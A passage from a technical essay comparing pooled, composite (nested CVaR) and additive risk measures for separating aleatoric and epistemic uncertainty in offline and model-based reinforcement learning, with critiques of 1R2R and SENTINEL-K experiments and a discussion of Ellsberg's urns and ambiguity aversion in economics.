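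The last tests added random horizontal forces, meant to resemble gusts of wind, to the hopping and walking robots. There were four datasets of each of three types. "Medium" data come from a half-trained policy, "Medium-Replay" data from the whole process of training that policy, and "Medium-Expert" data from a mixture of the half-trained policy and an expert. CQL and TD3+BC are risk-neutral methods that learn without a model of the environment. CQL keeps its value estimates low outside the data, and TD3+BC penalises departures from the logged actions. Averaging the published scores for the worst tenth of episodes gives:

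| Method | Medium | Medium-Replay | Medium-Expert | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 31.2 | 42.9 | 36.6 | 36.9 |
| CODAC | 32.4 | 34.4 | 36.5 | 34.4 |
| RAMBO | 25.5 | 36.2 | 25.6 | 29.1 |
| CQL | 36.8 | 31.5 | 58.9 | 42.4 |
| TD3+BC | 35.5 | 29.6 | 58.5 | 41.2 |

Rigter and colleagues report that 1R2R did best on the Medium and Medium-Replay data, but the averages clearly support this only for Medium-Replay. On the Medium data for the walking robot in strong wind, 1R2R scored 19.4 and TD3+BC scored 48.2. On Medium-Expert data, 1R2R scored far below both risk-neutral methods, which Rigter and colleagues attribute to a known weakness of model-based learning on data from several policies. On these tasks, 1R2R did worse with the Wang measure, averaging 33.5, than with CVaR, which Rigter and colleagues recommend by default.

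These losses are not evidence against pooling in particular. On Medium-Expert data, CQL also had a much higher average reward, 98 against 68, so it had learned a better policy. In the paper that introduced CODAC, a risk-neutral version of CODAC also did well on the worst tenth of episodes in another set of robot tasks, with random damage to the robot. This was probably because policies that did well on average on those datasets also did well in the worst cases. Benchmarks of this kind provide little evidence about how to measure risk, and none of the 1R2R experiments included a composite measure.

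### Later comparisons

*Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yoo and Woo, 2025) compares its method with 1R2R on the twelve D4RL datasets, using the scores from the 1R2R paper. Yoo and Woo's method learns several distributions of total reward and optimises the worst case among distributions close to them. It averaged 68.6 against 67.8 for 1R2R, and 85.4 against 82.0 without the three datasets from random policies. They did not run 1R2R on their finance and drone tasks, where the comparison would have been more informative because outcomes are random.

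Yoo and Woo also object that 1R2R's guarantee holds only if transitions are normally distributed. That is true of the penalty formula, but the reweighting of next states works for any distribution. The restriction comes from the networks, which each predict a normal distribution, so a single network cannot represent an action that can lead to either of two quite different states. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge this and propose more flexible models.

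Other later papers have mostly compared their methods with the older ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Distributional Offline Reinforcement Learning*, cite 1R2R but test against ORAAC and CODAC. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) uses the same two as its risk-averse offline baselines because it considers only model-free methods. *RAMAC* (2025) includes both, along with several newer methods but not 1R2R, in its main results on stochastic robot tasks. The strongest evidence for 1R2R in stochastic environments therefore still comes from its inventors.

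### Two actions that pooling cannot tell apart

Suppose two actions both have mean reward 10. The first is noisy but well understood, with σ_A = 4 and σ_E = 1. The second is predictable within each model, but the models disagree about it, with σ_A = 1 and σ_E = 4. Their scores are:

| Action | Pooled CVaR, α = 0.1 | Composite, α_A = 0.5 and α_E = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, well understood (4, 1) | 2.76 | 5.05 |
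| Predictable, poorly understood (1, 4) | 2.76 | 2.18 |

The pooled scores are equal because both actions have the same pooled distribution, a normal with mean 10 and variance 17. Changing the level or replacing CVaR with another risk measure would not separate them, since every pooled measure is computed from that distribution. The composite measure separates them because its outer level is stricter than its inner one. The tie is the right answer if a bad outcome is equally bad whatever its source.

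No pair of composite levels can match pooling for every action, because the composite measure adds the two standard deviations, whereas pooling takes the square root of the sum of their squares. With both levels at about 0.18, the composite measure gives 2.76 for the first two actions, as pooling does. But for a third action with mean 10 and both standard deviations equal to 3, the composite measure gives 1.3, while pooling gives 2.6.

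This difference matters for offline learning because a pooled measure can give little weight to epistemic uncertainty when the environment is noisy. At level 0.1, an epistemic standard deviation of 1 adds 1.76 to the penalty if the environment has no randomness, but only 0.22 (from 7.02 to 7.24) if σ_A is 4. A composite measure with an outer level of 0.1 adds 1.76 in both cases. With 1R2R, moderate disagreement between models therefore does less to keep the policy near its data when the environment is noisy. Very large disagreement still dominates the sum, so the policy would still avoid regions where it occurs. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists conflating the two uncertainties among the faults of traditional methods, arguing that it can misrepresent uncertainty where data are scarce.

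### Which measure is more cautious

If all distributions are normal and all levels are equal, the composite measure is always at least as cautious as the pooled one, because σ_A + σ_E is never less than √(σ_A² + σ_E²). The two-model example from the previous section shows that this does not hold in general, even though the composite measure applies aversion twice.

In that example, model 1 gives −10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, model 2 always gives −3, and the two are equally plausible. The pooled distribution is therefore −10 with probability 0.05, −3 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.45. Its worst half consists of all of the −10 and most of the −3, so

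pooled CVaR at 0.5 = (0.05 × (−10) + 0.45 × (−3)) / 0.5 = −3.7.

The composite score with both levels at 0.5 is −3, which is less cautious.

In the dual form, pooled CVaR can double the probability of any outcome, whichever model it comes from. The resulting weights put a probability of 0.1 on the disaster under model 1, 0.9 on the moderate loss under model 2, and none on the good outcomes of model 1. The composite measure instead assesses each model as a whole before comparing them. At an inner level of 0.5, model 1 still has lower risk than model 2, so the outer stage puts all the weight on model 2 and the disaster does not affect the score.

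There is, however, a general limit on how cautious the composite measure can be:

CVaR_{α_E}( CVaR_{α_A}(Z | M) ) ≥ CVaR_{α_A α_E}(Z).

The composite score is never below the pooled CVaR at the product of the two levels. The proof uses the composite measure's dual form, in which each model has a weight w of at most 1/α_E and each outcome within a model has a weight v of at most 1/α_A. Since w averages 1 across models and v averages 1 within each model, their product wv averages 1 overall. It is also at most 1/(α_A α_E).

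If several models can produce the same outcome, averaging wv over them gives that outcome a single weight, still within the limit. So for every reweighting the composite measure permits, pooled CVaR at level α_A α_E permits one with the same average reward. Pooled CVaR is the lowest average reward over all the reweightings it permits, so it cannot be higher than the composite measure.

For the two-model example with both levels at 0.5, the product is 0.25 and the pooled score at that level is −4.4, below the composite score of −3. With an inner level of 0.1 and an outer level of 0.5, both scores are −10, so the bound cannot be improved in general. For the two normal actions, the levels 0.5 and 0.1 have a product of 0.05. The pooled score at that level is 1.49, below both composite scores, 5.05 and 2.18.

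If one composite level is set to 1, the composite measure is neutral about that kind of uncertainty, and pooled CVaR at the other level is at least as cautious. A designer who replaces a pooled measure with a composite one can use this bound to rule out too much caution, but not too little. Someone who moves from a pooled level of 0.5 to two levels of 0.5 may expect more safety but get less than before, as in the two-model case.

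### Turning 1R2R into a composite method

Rigter and colleagues suggest composite measures as future work, citing Eriksson and colleagues. They say that adjusting the two aversions independently might be important for strong performance "if the estimation of each source of uncertainty is poorly calibrated", but they do not test this.

Only the third and fourth steps of the algorithm would need to change. The program would draw several next states from each of the five models instead of drawing them from the pooled prediction. It would compute the inner CVaR of each model's draws, rank the models by the result, and shift the belief towards the worst. It would then pick a model according to the new belief, and one of that model's next states according to the inner weights.

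Ten draws are too few for this. Five models would get two draws each on average, and if the program kept drawing at random from the pool, at least one model would get none in almost half of all steps. Even with exactly two draws per model, the worst half of a model's draws is a single state, so any inner level below 0.5 would give the same result as 0.5, just as very low outer levels all give the same result in a small ensemble.

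The shortage of draws also distorts the outer stage, since a model can look bad because its two draws were unlucky. Suppose that all five models predict the same distribution, the inner level is 0.5 and the outer level is 0.2 or less. There is no epistemic uncertainty, so the correct penalty is 0.80σ_A. But the program would take the lower of each model's two draws and then the lowest of those five values, which is the lowest of ten draws from the same distribution. That value is on average 1.54σ_A below the mean, so the program would almost double the penalty by counting sampling noise as epistemic uncertainty.

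An inner level of 0.1 needs at least ten draws per model, or 50 per step, for the tail to contain one whole draw. Rigter and colleagues tried 50 draws with the pooled version on the six noisy datasets for the walking robot. Scores for the worst tenth of episodes fell on four and rose on two, so extra draws bring no benefit by themselves. The inner stage could also avoid sampling. Each network outputs the mean and spread of its prediction, so the program can compute the inner CVaR directly if value is roughly linear over that range, as the penalty formula assumes. That would remove the sampling error but make the inner penalty depend entirely on how well each network estimates its own noise.

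## Adding two separate penalties

An additive risk measure starts from the average reward m and subtracts a penalty for each kind of uncertainty, each with its own weight:

additive score = m − w_A × aleatoric uncertainty − w_E × epistemic uncertainty.

Designers usually measure the two uncertainties as standard deviations or variances. The method needs only three numbers for each option, and the designer can adjust each weight separately.

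In the normal case where every model has the same amount of noise, using two separate standard-deviation penalties is equivalent to a composite measure. The composite score is m − k(α_A)σ_A − k(α_E)σ_E, where k(α_A) and k(α_E) are the penalty weights. Any pair of positive weights therefore corresponds to a pair of CVaR levels. Weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 correspond to levels of about 0.70, 0.38 and 0.06.

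### Where the weighted sum and the composite measure differ

The two methods give different scores when distributions are not normal. In the earlier two-model example, model 1 returns −10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and model 2 always returns −3. The mean is −2, the models' averages have a standard deviation of 1, and the average variance within the models is 4.5, so σ_A is 2.12. Taking the weights that would match each pair of levels in the normal case gives:

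| Inner level | Outer level | Composite score | Additive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | −4.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −10 | −6.5 |

The weighted sum is stricter in the first row and more lenient in the second. It uses the average amount of noise, so it doesn't reflect that all the noise comes from one rare disaster in model 1.

The same loss of information matters for normal rewards if the models disagree about the noise. Suppose, for the new drug, each 3-point drop in a model's average effect comes with a 1.5-point rise in its σ_A. At an inner level of 0.5, the standard deviation of the inner scores is then 3 + 0.798 × 1.5 = 4.2, so the composite measure's outer penalty at level 0.1 is 7.4. The weighted sum's epistemic penalty stays at 5.3 because it depends only on the spread of the averages.

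Using standard deviations also brings back the lottery-ticket problem. If the free ticket's prize depends on which model is true, an epistemic weight of 1 again ranks the ticket below having no ticket, whereas nested CVaR never gives it a score below zero.

Penalising variances makes the ranking depend on the unit of measurement. Compare a sure reward of 5 with a reward that has mean 10 and standard deviation 2. With a weight of 1 on the variance, the uncertain reward scores 10 − 4 = 6 and ranks higher. If we count in half-points, the means and the standard deviation double, but the variance quadruples. The sure reward then scores 10 and the uncertain one 20 − 16 = 4, so the sure reward ranks higher. A designer who penalises variances therefore has to choose new weights whenever the scale of the rewards changes.

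### Two weights under one square root

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, proposed a criterion with two weights for learning from a fixed log of data. They used a Bayesian neural network, which has a belief over its own parameters, and gave it an extra random input to represent chance. Restated for rewards, their penalty at each time step is

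√(w_E²σ_E² + w_A²σ_A²),

and they subtract the sum of these penalties from the expected total reward.

The square root makes this closer to pooling, although Eriksson and colleagues describe it as a weighted sum of variances. With equal weights, the penalty is the pooled standard deviation multiplied by the weight. Unequal weights can give different scores to the two actions that scored the same under pooling. With weights of 0.798 for chance and 1.755 for ignorance, the noisy, well-understood action scores 6.4 and the predictable, poorly understood one scores 2.9. But noise still reduces how much ignorance adds to the penalty, as it does in pooling. An epistemic standard deviation of 1 adds 1.76 if there is no noise and 0.45 if σ_A is 4.

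Depeweg and colleagues tested the criterion on two simulators, one of a generic industrial plant and one of a wind turbine. The logs came from policies with little randomness, so they left much of each environment unexplored. On the industrial simulator, a policy trained without any penalty did much worse than its model predicted, and the gap appeared after about 20 steps. A penalty on epistemic uncertainty made the model's predictions more accurate and lowered the actual cost. Stronger penalties reduced the model's error further but raised the cost again.

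The best weight for chance was 0 on the industrial simulator, where any aversion to chance made results worse, and 7.5 on the wind turbine, where turbulence makes noisy conditions harmful. This difference is a good argument for having two weights, but it makes choosing them difficult for an offline learner, which lacks the true simulators that Depeweg and colleagues used to compare policies. The weight of 7.5 is also hard to interpret, because for a normally distributed reward it would correspond to CVaR at a level of about one in ten trillion.

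They justify the epistemic term by showing that it equals the expected squared gap between predicted and true average costs, provided that the belief is calibrated, meaning that the true model is a random draw from it. Their split between the two uncertainties agreed with a slow reference method under one way of training the network, but not under others. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that, for this type of network, a common approximate training method reproduced the data well but split the uncertainty inaccurately. If some of the epistemic uncertainty ends up in the aleatoric term, it is penalized with the weight the designer chose for aleatoric uncertainty.

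### When the epistemic term is a bonus

An agent that can still collect data has a reason to seek out what it does not understand. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Robaglia et al., 2019) uses epistemic uncertainty this way. For each action, the agent draws a value from a normal distribution with the estimated reward as its mean and the epistemic uncertainty as its variance, then takes the action with the highest draw. This rule, known as Thompson sampling, makes the agent more likely to try poorly understood actions. In a pole-balancing task, the agent learned more slowly than one that explored by taking random actions, but coped better with unfamiliar starting positions.

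A 2020 revision of the paper introduces an agent, UA-DQN, which also subtracts a weighted aleatoric standard deviation from the mean before the draw. Eriksson and colleagues cite the work as an example of additive risk, but UA-DQN penalises only aleatoric uncertainty.

*Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2023), first published at a robotics conference as *Risk-Averse Zero-Order Trajectory Optimization*, explicitly gives the two terms opposite signs. Its planner simulates many action sequences with an ensemble of five networks. It penalises aleatoric uncertainty by adding a weighted standard deviation to the cost of each sequence, and rewards epistemic uncertainty by subtracting one. It also heavily penalises sequences whose probability of entering a forbidden region, computed from both uncertainties together, exceeds a limit.

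In one test, an agent had to cross lava by one of three bridges, and random gusts hit the shortest one. The planner explored widely with the bonus, but without it settled on the first route that worked, and its model learned little about the others. Vlastelica and colleagues then varied the penalty for chance, using a model trained on the data gathered with the bonus. The agent reached the goal in 58 per cent of 50 runs without the penalty and in up to 96 per cent with it, although very large penalty weights made the agent so cautious that it moved slowly.

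These penalties measure uncertainty about the predicted state rather than the reward, so they apply even to unpredictable details that don't affect the reward. The epistemic term also adds two quantities with different units, the variance of the networks' means and the variance of their variances. As a result, the weights have no fixed meaning, and a weight that works in one environment may not work in another.

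Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, use the other sign and penalise action sequences on which an ensemble disagrees. This kept the agent in familiar regions but reduced its reward. The right sign depends on whether the agent can learn from what it tries. In offline learning it can't, so a bonus would only lead the policy away from its data. A weighted sum can represent either attitude by changing the sign of w_E. A composite measure with CVaR as its outer measure can penalise epistemic uncertainty or be neutral to it, but can't reward it.

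### What the theorem on additive risk covers

Eriksson and colleagues prove that additive risk is a special case of composite risk in which the outer measure is a plain average. They conclude that adding penalties underestimates the effect of epistemic uncertainty.

The result depends on how they define additive risk. They first define aleatoric risk as the average of the models' inner scores minus the inner measure of the pooled distribution. The additive risk adds the pooled score back:

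(average inner score − pooled score) + pooled score = average inner score.

The notation for the last term on the left is loose, but the result holds only if that term is the pooled score. The pooled scores then cancel, leaving a measure with no free weights and no aversion to ignorance. For the new drug, with a normal belief and an inner level of 0.5, the measure is 6.8 whether σ_E is 3 or 30.

By the second half of the theorem, composite risk is at least as averse as additive risk. This follows directly from the definition, because an averse outer measure never gives a higher score than the average. Neither half applies to a weighted sum with two free weights, where the designer can set the penalty for epistemic uncertainty as high as they like.

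### SENTINEL-K

To use composite risk in reinforcement learning, Eriksson and colleagues built an algorithm called SENTINEL-K, where K is the number of networks in the ensemble. Unlike 1R2R, it learns by acting in the environment and does not simulate what happens next. Each network directly predicts a distribution over the total future reward of each action, in the form of probabilities for 51 possible values. The algorithm works as follows:

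1. Store each new experience and give each network a one-in-three chance of learning from it, so that the networks see different data.
2. For each available action, apply the inner risk measure to every network's predicted distribution.
3. Give each network a weight, then apply the outer risk measure across the networks.
4. Take the action with the highest score, observe the result and return to step 1. Update the networks at regular intervals.

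The third step contains an unresolved discrepancy. Eriksson and colleagues write that the weights favour accurate networks. Since the true distribution is unknown, they judge accuracy by how far a network's prediction diverges from the ensemble's average prediction. But the printed weight is proportional to exp(λ × divergence), with λ positive, so networks that diverge more get more weight. The version in the 2022 conference proceedings has the same formula.

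The paper's numerical example follows the formula. When λ is 1, three networks with divergences of 0.48, 0.92 and 0.74 get weights of 0.26, 0.40 and 0.34. As λ grows, all the weight goes to the second network. The text describes this network as the most similar to the average, but it is the most divergent. With a minus sign in the formula, the weights at λ = 1 would be 0.41, 0.27 and 0.32. The experiments may have used the correct sign, but the paper does not make this clear.

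The printed algorithm also multiplies each network's inner score by its weight, instead of treating the weight as that network's probability. If the algorithm were run as printed, two networks with the same inner score of 20 and weights of 0.26 and 0.40 would enter the outer stage as 5.2 and 8, and the outer measure would penalise the difference even though the networks agree.

### The highway experiment

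The main test is a driving simulator with five lanes and ten other vehicles. An episode ends after a crash or 40 time steps, and the reward depends on speed and on keeping to the right lane. Eriksson and colleagues ran each method 20 times for 100,000 steps and counted the crashes along the way. Both CVaR levels were 0.25 for the composite version. The ± figures are standard errors:

| Method | Average reward | Average of worst quarter | Crashes |
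|---|---|---|---|
| SENTINEL-4, composite | 27.4 | 24.2 | 341 ± 44 |
| SENTINEL-4, additive | 26.8 | 21.5 | 646 ± 128 |
| SENTINEL-4, risk-neutral | 26.6 | 20.9 | 617 ± 100 |
| Single network, risk-neutral | 26.0 | 19.5 | 840 ± 150 |
| UA-DQN | 24.5 | 16.9 | 1,061 ± 14 |

The composite version did best on every measure, including average reward. Caution did not lower the average reward here because the reward discourages unsafe driving.

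The "additive" version is the one from the theorem, which is averse to chance and neutral about ignorance. Aversion to chance alone therefore made no detectable difference to the number of crashes (646 against 617). Adding aversion to ignorance roughly halved the number of crashes, a difference of a little over two standard errors. This is reasonable evidence that aversion to epistemic uncertainty helped in this task. It does not show that composing risks is better than adding two penalties, because no method in the table subtracts a penalty for ignorance. Eriksson and colleagues also did not test aversion to ignorance alone, which might have done just as well.

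The comparison with UA-DQN is even weaker evidence about the formula, because UA-DQN favors actions with high epistemic uncertainty, uses a different network, and ran with only one pair of settings. SENTINEL-4 also took about 36,400 seconds per run, compared with 13,700 for UA-DQN.

### A comparison with pooled risk as the yardstick

Eriksson and colleagues also compare the two measures without learning. They draw 100 normal distributions with random means, variances and weights, and compute the CVaR of data from the whole mixture. They estimate this CVaR once with the composite measure, using the same level at both stages, and once with their additive measure. Over 100 repetitions, the additive measure always understated the risk and the composite measure came closer, especially at levels below 0.5.

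The test uses pooled CVaR as its standard. Anyone who wants pooled CVaR can compute it directly from the mixture, as Eriksson and colleagues do, so the test gives no reason to use a composite measure. The additive measure's error was also inevitable, because an average of the models' CVaRs can never be more cautious than pooled CVaR at the same level, by the bound in the previous section.

Whether the composite measure is closer than the additive one to the pooled measure depends on the example. In the normal case with equal levels, the penalties are proportional to σ_A for the additive measure, σ_A + σ_E for the composite one and √(σ_A² + σ_E²) for the pooled one. If both standard deviations are 1, these are 1, 2 and 1.41, so the additive measure is closer. The composite measure is closer only when σ_E is more than four thirds of σ_A.

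### Equal levels throughout

None of these experiments combined two unequal CVaR levels, so they cannot show whether a designer gains anything by setting the levels separately, which is the main attraction of a composite measure. The appendix lists 0.25 for both CVaR levels in the highway test. In a pole-balancing task, Eriksson and colleagues also tried different types of measure: CVaR at 0.25 for both stages, the Wang measure with the same setting for both, and two combinations of CVaR with standard deviation. All four performed similarly.

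### Additive risk in exploration

Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2023) also criticise additive risk in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration*. They argue that because epistemic uncertainty shrinks during training and aleatoric uncertainty does not, a weighted sum underestimates the effect of epistemic uncertainty and leads to excessive risk-taking. They are right that only epistemic uncertainty shrinks, but this is not a problem specific to adding, because the composite measure's outer penalty also shrinks, as it should when there is less left to learn. Excessive risk-taking is a danger for agents that treat aleatoric uncertainty as a reason to explore, since exploration cannot remove it, whereas penalising aleatoric uncertainty discourages risk-taking.

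In their alternative, the agent learns one distribution of total reward that takes the belief into account, and picks the action with the highest mean minus variance. The weight on the variance is fixed at 1, and the agent's choices change with the scale of the rewards. They call the combined uncertainty "composite", but the rule is not a composite measure in the sense used here.

In two Atari games and a highway simulator, Malekzadeh and colleagues found that their agent earned more reward than an agent guided by epistemic uncertainty, one guided by aleatoric uncertainty and one guided by a weighted combination of the two. The four agents also differ in how they represent and learn the distribution of rewards, so the results do not isolate the effect of the formula. A cleaner test would train one ensemble, vary only the rule that turns its predictions into a score, and tune the additive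 rule's two weights as carefully as the composite rule's two aversion levels.

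## Whether model uncertainty deserves its own level of aversion

A designer might want separate aversion levels for either of two reasons. First, the ensemble may understate uncertainty about the model, and a stricter outer level could compensate. Second, even if the ensemble represents that uncertainty correctly, the designer may mind it more than randomness in the outcomes. Economists have argued since 1961 about whether this preference makes sense.

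### Ellsberg's urns

The argument began with Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty Aversion* (Halevy and Feltkamp, 2005) restates one of his examples, which has two urns of 100 balls each. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The second also holds only red and black balls, but the bettor doesn't know how many of each. The bettor picks an urn and a colour, draws a ball from that urn, and wins $100 if the ball is the chosen colour. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer the first urn.

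No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this. Someone who prefers red from the first urn to red from the second must think the second urn's chance of red is below one half. By the same reasoning, they must think its chance of black is also below one half, but the two chances must add up to one.

Ellsberg considered these choices deliberate and orderly. He wrote that people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate. An outer CVaR similarly shifts probability towards the worst models. What economists call "ambiguity" corresponds to epistemic uncertainty here.

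### The smooth ambiguity model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a formula that fits Ellsberg's choices and keeps beliefs apart from attitudes. In the notation used so far, the value of a reward Z is

E[ φ( E[u(Z) | M] ) ].

The inner average is the expected utility under one model, and the outer average runs over models, weighted by the belief. The function u describes the decision-maker's attitude to chance, and φ describes the attitude to ambiguity. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as it rises, the decision-maker dislikes a spread in expected utility across models. One situation Klibanoff and colleagues consider is a manager whose experts give different probabilities of success, much like a designer with an ensemble.

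Suppose a bet pays 100 on red, u is linear and φ is the square root. For an urn known to be half red, the average payout is 50. Taking the square root and then squaring it to return to units of money gives 50 again. A second urn is equally likely to be 0, 50 or 100 per cent red, so its average payout could be 0, 50 or 100. The square roots of these payouts are 0, 7.07 and 10, and their mean is 5.69, which squares to about 32. The bet is therefore worth about 18 less on the second urn, although the pooled chance of red is one half for both.

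Ordinary risk aversion can't produce this gap. A bettor who applied the square root to the payout itself would value either urn at 25.

Klibanoff and colleagues derive the formula in steps that match a composite measure. For each model, they find the inner score, which is the sure payment the decision-maker would accept in place of the bet if that model were true. They then treat these payments as a lottery over models and evaluate it with a second utility function, v. φ is concave exactly when v is more concave than u, so ambiguity aversion means being more averse to uncertainty about models than to chance. In the urn example, a composite measure with a neutral inner level and an outer CVaR at about 0.74 would also give 32.

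The smooth model does not match nested CVaR exactly. If v and u are the same, φ is a straight line and only the pooled distribution matters in the smooth model, whereas nested CVaR with equal levels generally differs from pooled CVaR. The smooth model's scores also need not be coherent. For example, adding a guaranteed 100 to the bet on the second urn raises its value from 32 to 147, an increase of 115 rather than the 100 that coherence requires.

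### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian who maximises expected utility needs only the pooled distribution, because expected utility is an average over both models and outcomes. However risk-averse they are, they will be indifferent between Ellsberg's urns if they think red and black equally likely in the second. On this view, as in 1R2R, the source of a risk does not matter.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that anyone who departs from this standard will make choices that most economists would call irrational. Their examples mostly use a worst-case rule, but the same problems arise with a composite measure. Suppose that one third of the balls in an urn are black and the rest are either all red or all yellow, with equal probability. A winning bet pays 10. The inner measure is the plain average, and the outer measure is CVaR at 0.25, so each bet's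 score is its average under the worse model:

| Bet | Average if the rest are red | Average if the rest are yellow | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Red | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 3.3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Red or yellow | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

"Red or yellow" is the best bet. Suppose the bettor already holds the bet on yellow and can add either black or red after hearing whether the ball is yellow. The bettor plans to add red, then hears that the ball is not yellow. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the rest of the urn is yellow falls from one half to one quarter. If the rest is yellow, the ball must be black and a bet on red is worthless. At an outer level of 0.25, that possibility alone determines red's score, which is 0, while black still scores 3.3. The bettor switches to black and ends up with "black or yellow", which has half the score of the original plan.

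A bettor who does not foresee the switch might pay a small fee for this arrangement, even if "black or yellow" was available without the fee, and would then be worse off whatever colour comes up. A bettor who does foresee it would pay up to 3.3 to avoid being told, for free, whether the ball is yellow.

The bettor could also resolve to stick to the plan, but then money already spent affects the choice. On hearing "not yellow", two bettors with the same information and the same remaining options would choose differently. One who paid 3 for the bet on yellow would choose red, because that was the plan, while one who declined to pay would choose black.

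### What the replies establish

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the bettor who refuses to listen is trading the value of information against the value of commitment, and does not dislike information as such. If the bettor could commit in advance to choosing red, hearing the news would do no harm, and in other problems it would help. Siniscalchi grants that paying for a result that is worse in every case is irrational, but does not consider the other responses irrational.

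More generally, according to Siniscalchi, a theory can fully keep only two of three properties: it can represent any attitude to ambiguity, people's choices depend only on what can still happen, and people carry out their plans as made. The most popular approach in applications cannot represent every attitude to ambiguity, and under it people do not always carry out their plans.

A designer can often commit software to a plan by scoring whole policies before deployment and having the program follow the best one without reconsidering. The sunk-cost objection remains, since the program's choice in a given situation could depend on branches of the plan that are no longer possible.

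Inconsistent plans are also a poor reason to prefer pooled CVaR to a composite measure. Siniscalchi points out that a similar conflict affects rules that depart from expected utility even when all the probabilities are known. CVaR is such a rule, so a designer who uses it has already accepted this problem. This leaves only the first half of the Bayesian objection, that two options with the same pooled distribution should get the same score.

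Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with the critics that the literature has not shown ambiguity aversion to be rational, but thinks ambiguity itself is a reason to depart from expected utility. His alternative is robustness, in which a person who cannot settle on one belief looks for a choice that is not arbitrary. His example is a version of Pascal's wager. A religion that promises a great reward may look worth adopting when it is the only one available. But if there are more than twenty equally credible religions, each punishing followers of the others, picking one at random is worse than a secular life, whether or not any of their gods exists.

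A robust choice can depend on which other options are available. A composite measure scores each option without regard to the others, so it can't represent this dependence. Nehring calls ambiguity aversion a "semi-rational" response that results from insisting that choices be consistent across sets of options.

### Errors that every run shares

A Bayesian can accept a better argument for being more averse to epistemic than to aleatoric uncertainty. When a policy is run many times, chance differences between runs tend to average out, but an error in the model affects every run.

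Halevy and Feltkamp show the effect with two draws instead of one. The bettor wins $100 for each red ball, and both draws come from urns with the same composition. In the unknown urns, every number of red balls from 0 to 100 is equally likely.

| Total payout | Known urns | Unknown urns |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| $100 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| $200 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The average is $100 in both columns, but the unknown urns give a wider spread because a bad composition lowers the odds on both draws, so any risk-averse bettor prefers the known urns. With square-root utility, the known urns are worth about $73 and the unknown ones about $65. For a single draw, the two are worth the same. Halevy and Feltkamp suggest that people learn a rule from situations like the two-draw bet, such as buying a used car whose parts share one history, and then apply it to Ellsberg's single draw.

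The same calculation works for a policy. If the rewards are normal and the runs are independent once the model is fixed, the average reward over n runs has variance

σ_A²/n + σ_E².

This separates the two actions with mean 10 that pooling could not tell apart, one with σ_A = 4 and σ_E = 1 and the other with the values swapped. A single CVaR at level 0.1, applied to the average reward over all the runs, gives:

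| Number of runs | Noisy, well understood | Predictable, poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| 10 | 7.17 | 2.96 |
| 100 | 8.11 | 2.98 |

The designer uses only one level of aversion here but applies it to the whole deployment instead of a single run. As the number of runs grows, chance variation cancels out and the score approaches the CVaR of the models' averages, which is the composite measure with an inner level of 1.

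A designer who also cares about each individual result has reason to use two levels of aversion. Suppose a hospital values each patient's result with a risk-averse utility function u, and values the whole programme as φ of the average of u over its patients. With enough patients, that average settles at E[u(Z) | M], so the expected value of the programme is E[φ(E[u(Z) | M])]. This is the smooth ambiguity formula, but here φ describes how much the hospital minds poor results across all its patients. The hospital is maximising ordinary expected utility, so it has reason to use two levels even if it has no special aversion to model uncertainty.

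This argument also answers a more philosophical objection from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who quote de Finetti's remark that "probabilities do not exist" and infer that, on a strictly subjective view, ambiguity aversion is caution about nothing. Enough runs would reveal which model was right, so the uncertainty is about something the designer could discover. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, study this case of the smooth model, in which the decision-maker believes data can reveal the true probabilities.

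However, this argument holds only if the designer considers widespread failure worse than the same expected number of failures scattered at random. If a thousand bad results are exactly a thousand times as bad as one, φ is a straight line and shared errors need no extra aversion. Considering widespread failure worse is plausible for an insurer that could go bankrupt or a hospital that could run out of intensive-care beds, but not for every application.

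The argument also limits how much extra caution is justified. Halevy and Feltkamp calculate that, with two draws, any bettor who prefers more money to less would choose the unknown urns over known urns with 42 or fewer red balls. How much stricter the outer level should be depends on the number of runs and the designer's attitude to the total.

### Aversion to ignorance alone

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, penalise only epistemic uncertainty. Their criterion, from two years before SENTINEL, is

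(1/β) log E[ exp(β E[R | M]) ],

where R is the total reward of an episode and a negative β means aversion. It is a smooth ambiguity model with a straight-line u and an exponential φ, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of reward. For a normal belief, it equals m − |β|σ_E²/2. With σ_E = 3 and β = −0.5 the penalty is 2.25, however noisy the outcomes are within each model. Like any variance penalty, it depends on the unit of reward.

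They justify the choice with self-driving cars, whose surroundings they describe as nearly deterministic, so that most of the uncertainty comes from missing information. This is a good reason to measure epistemic uncertainty, but not to give it a separate level of aversion, because when σ_A is close to zero, a pooled measure already penalises almost nothing except epistemic uncertainty. The argument from shared errors supports their criterion better, since it leads to neutrality about aleatoric uncertainty when there are many runs and only the total matters.

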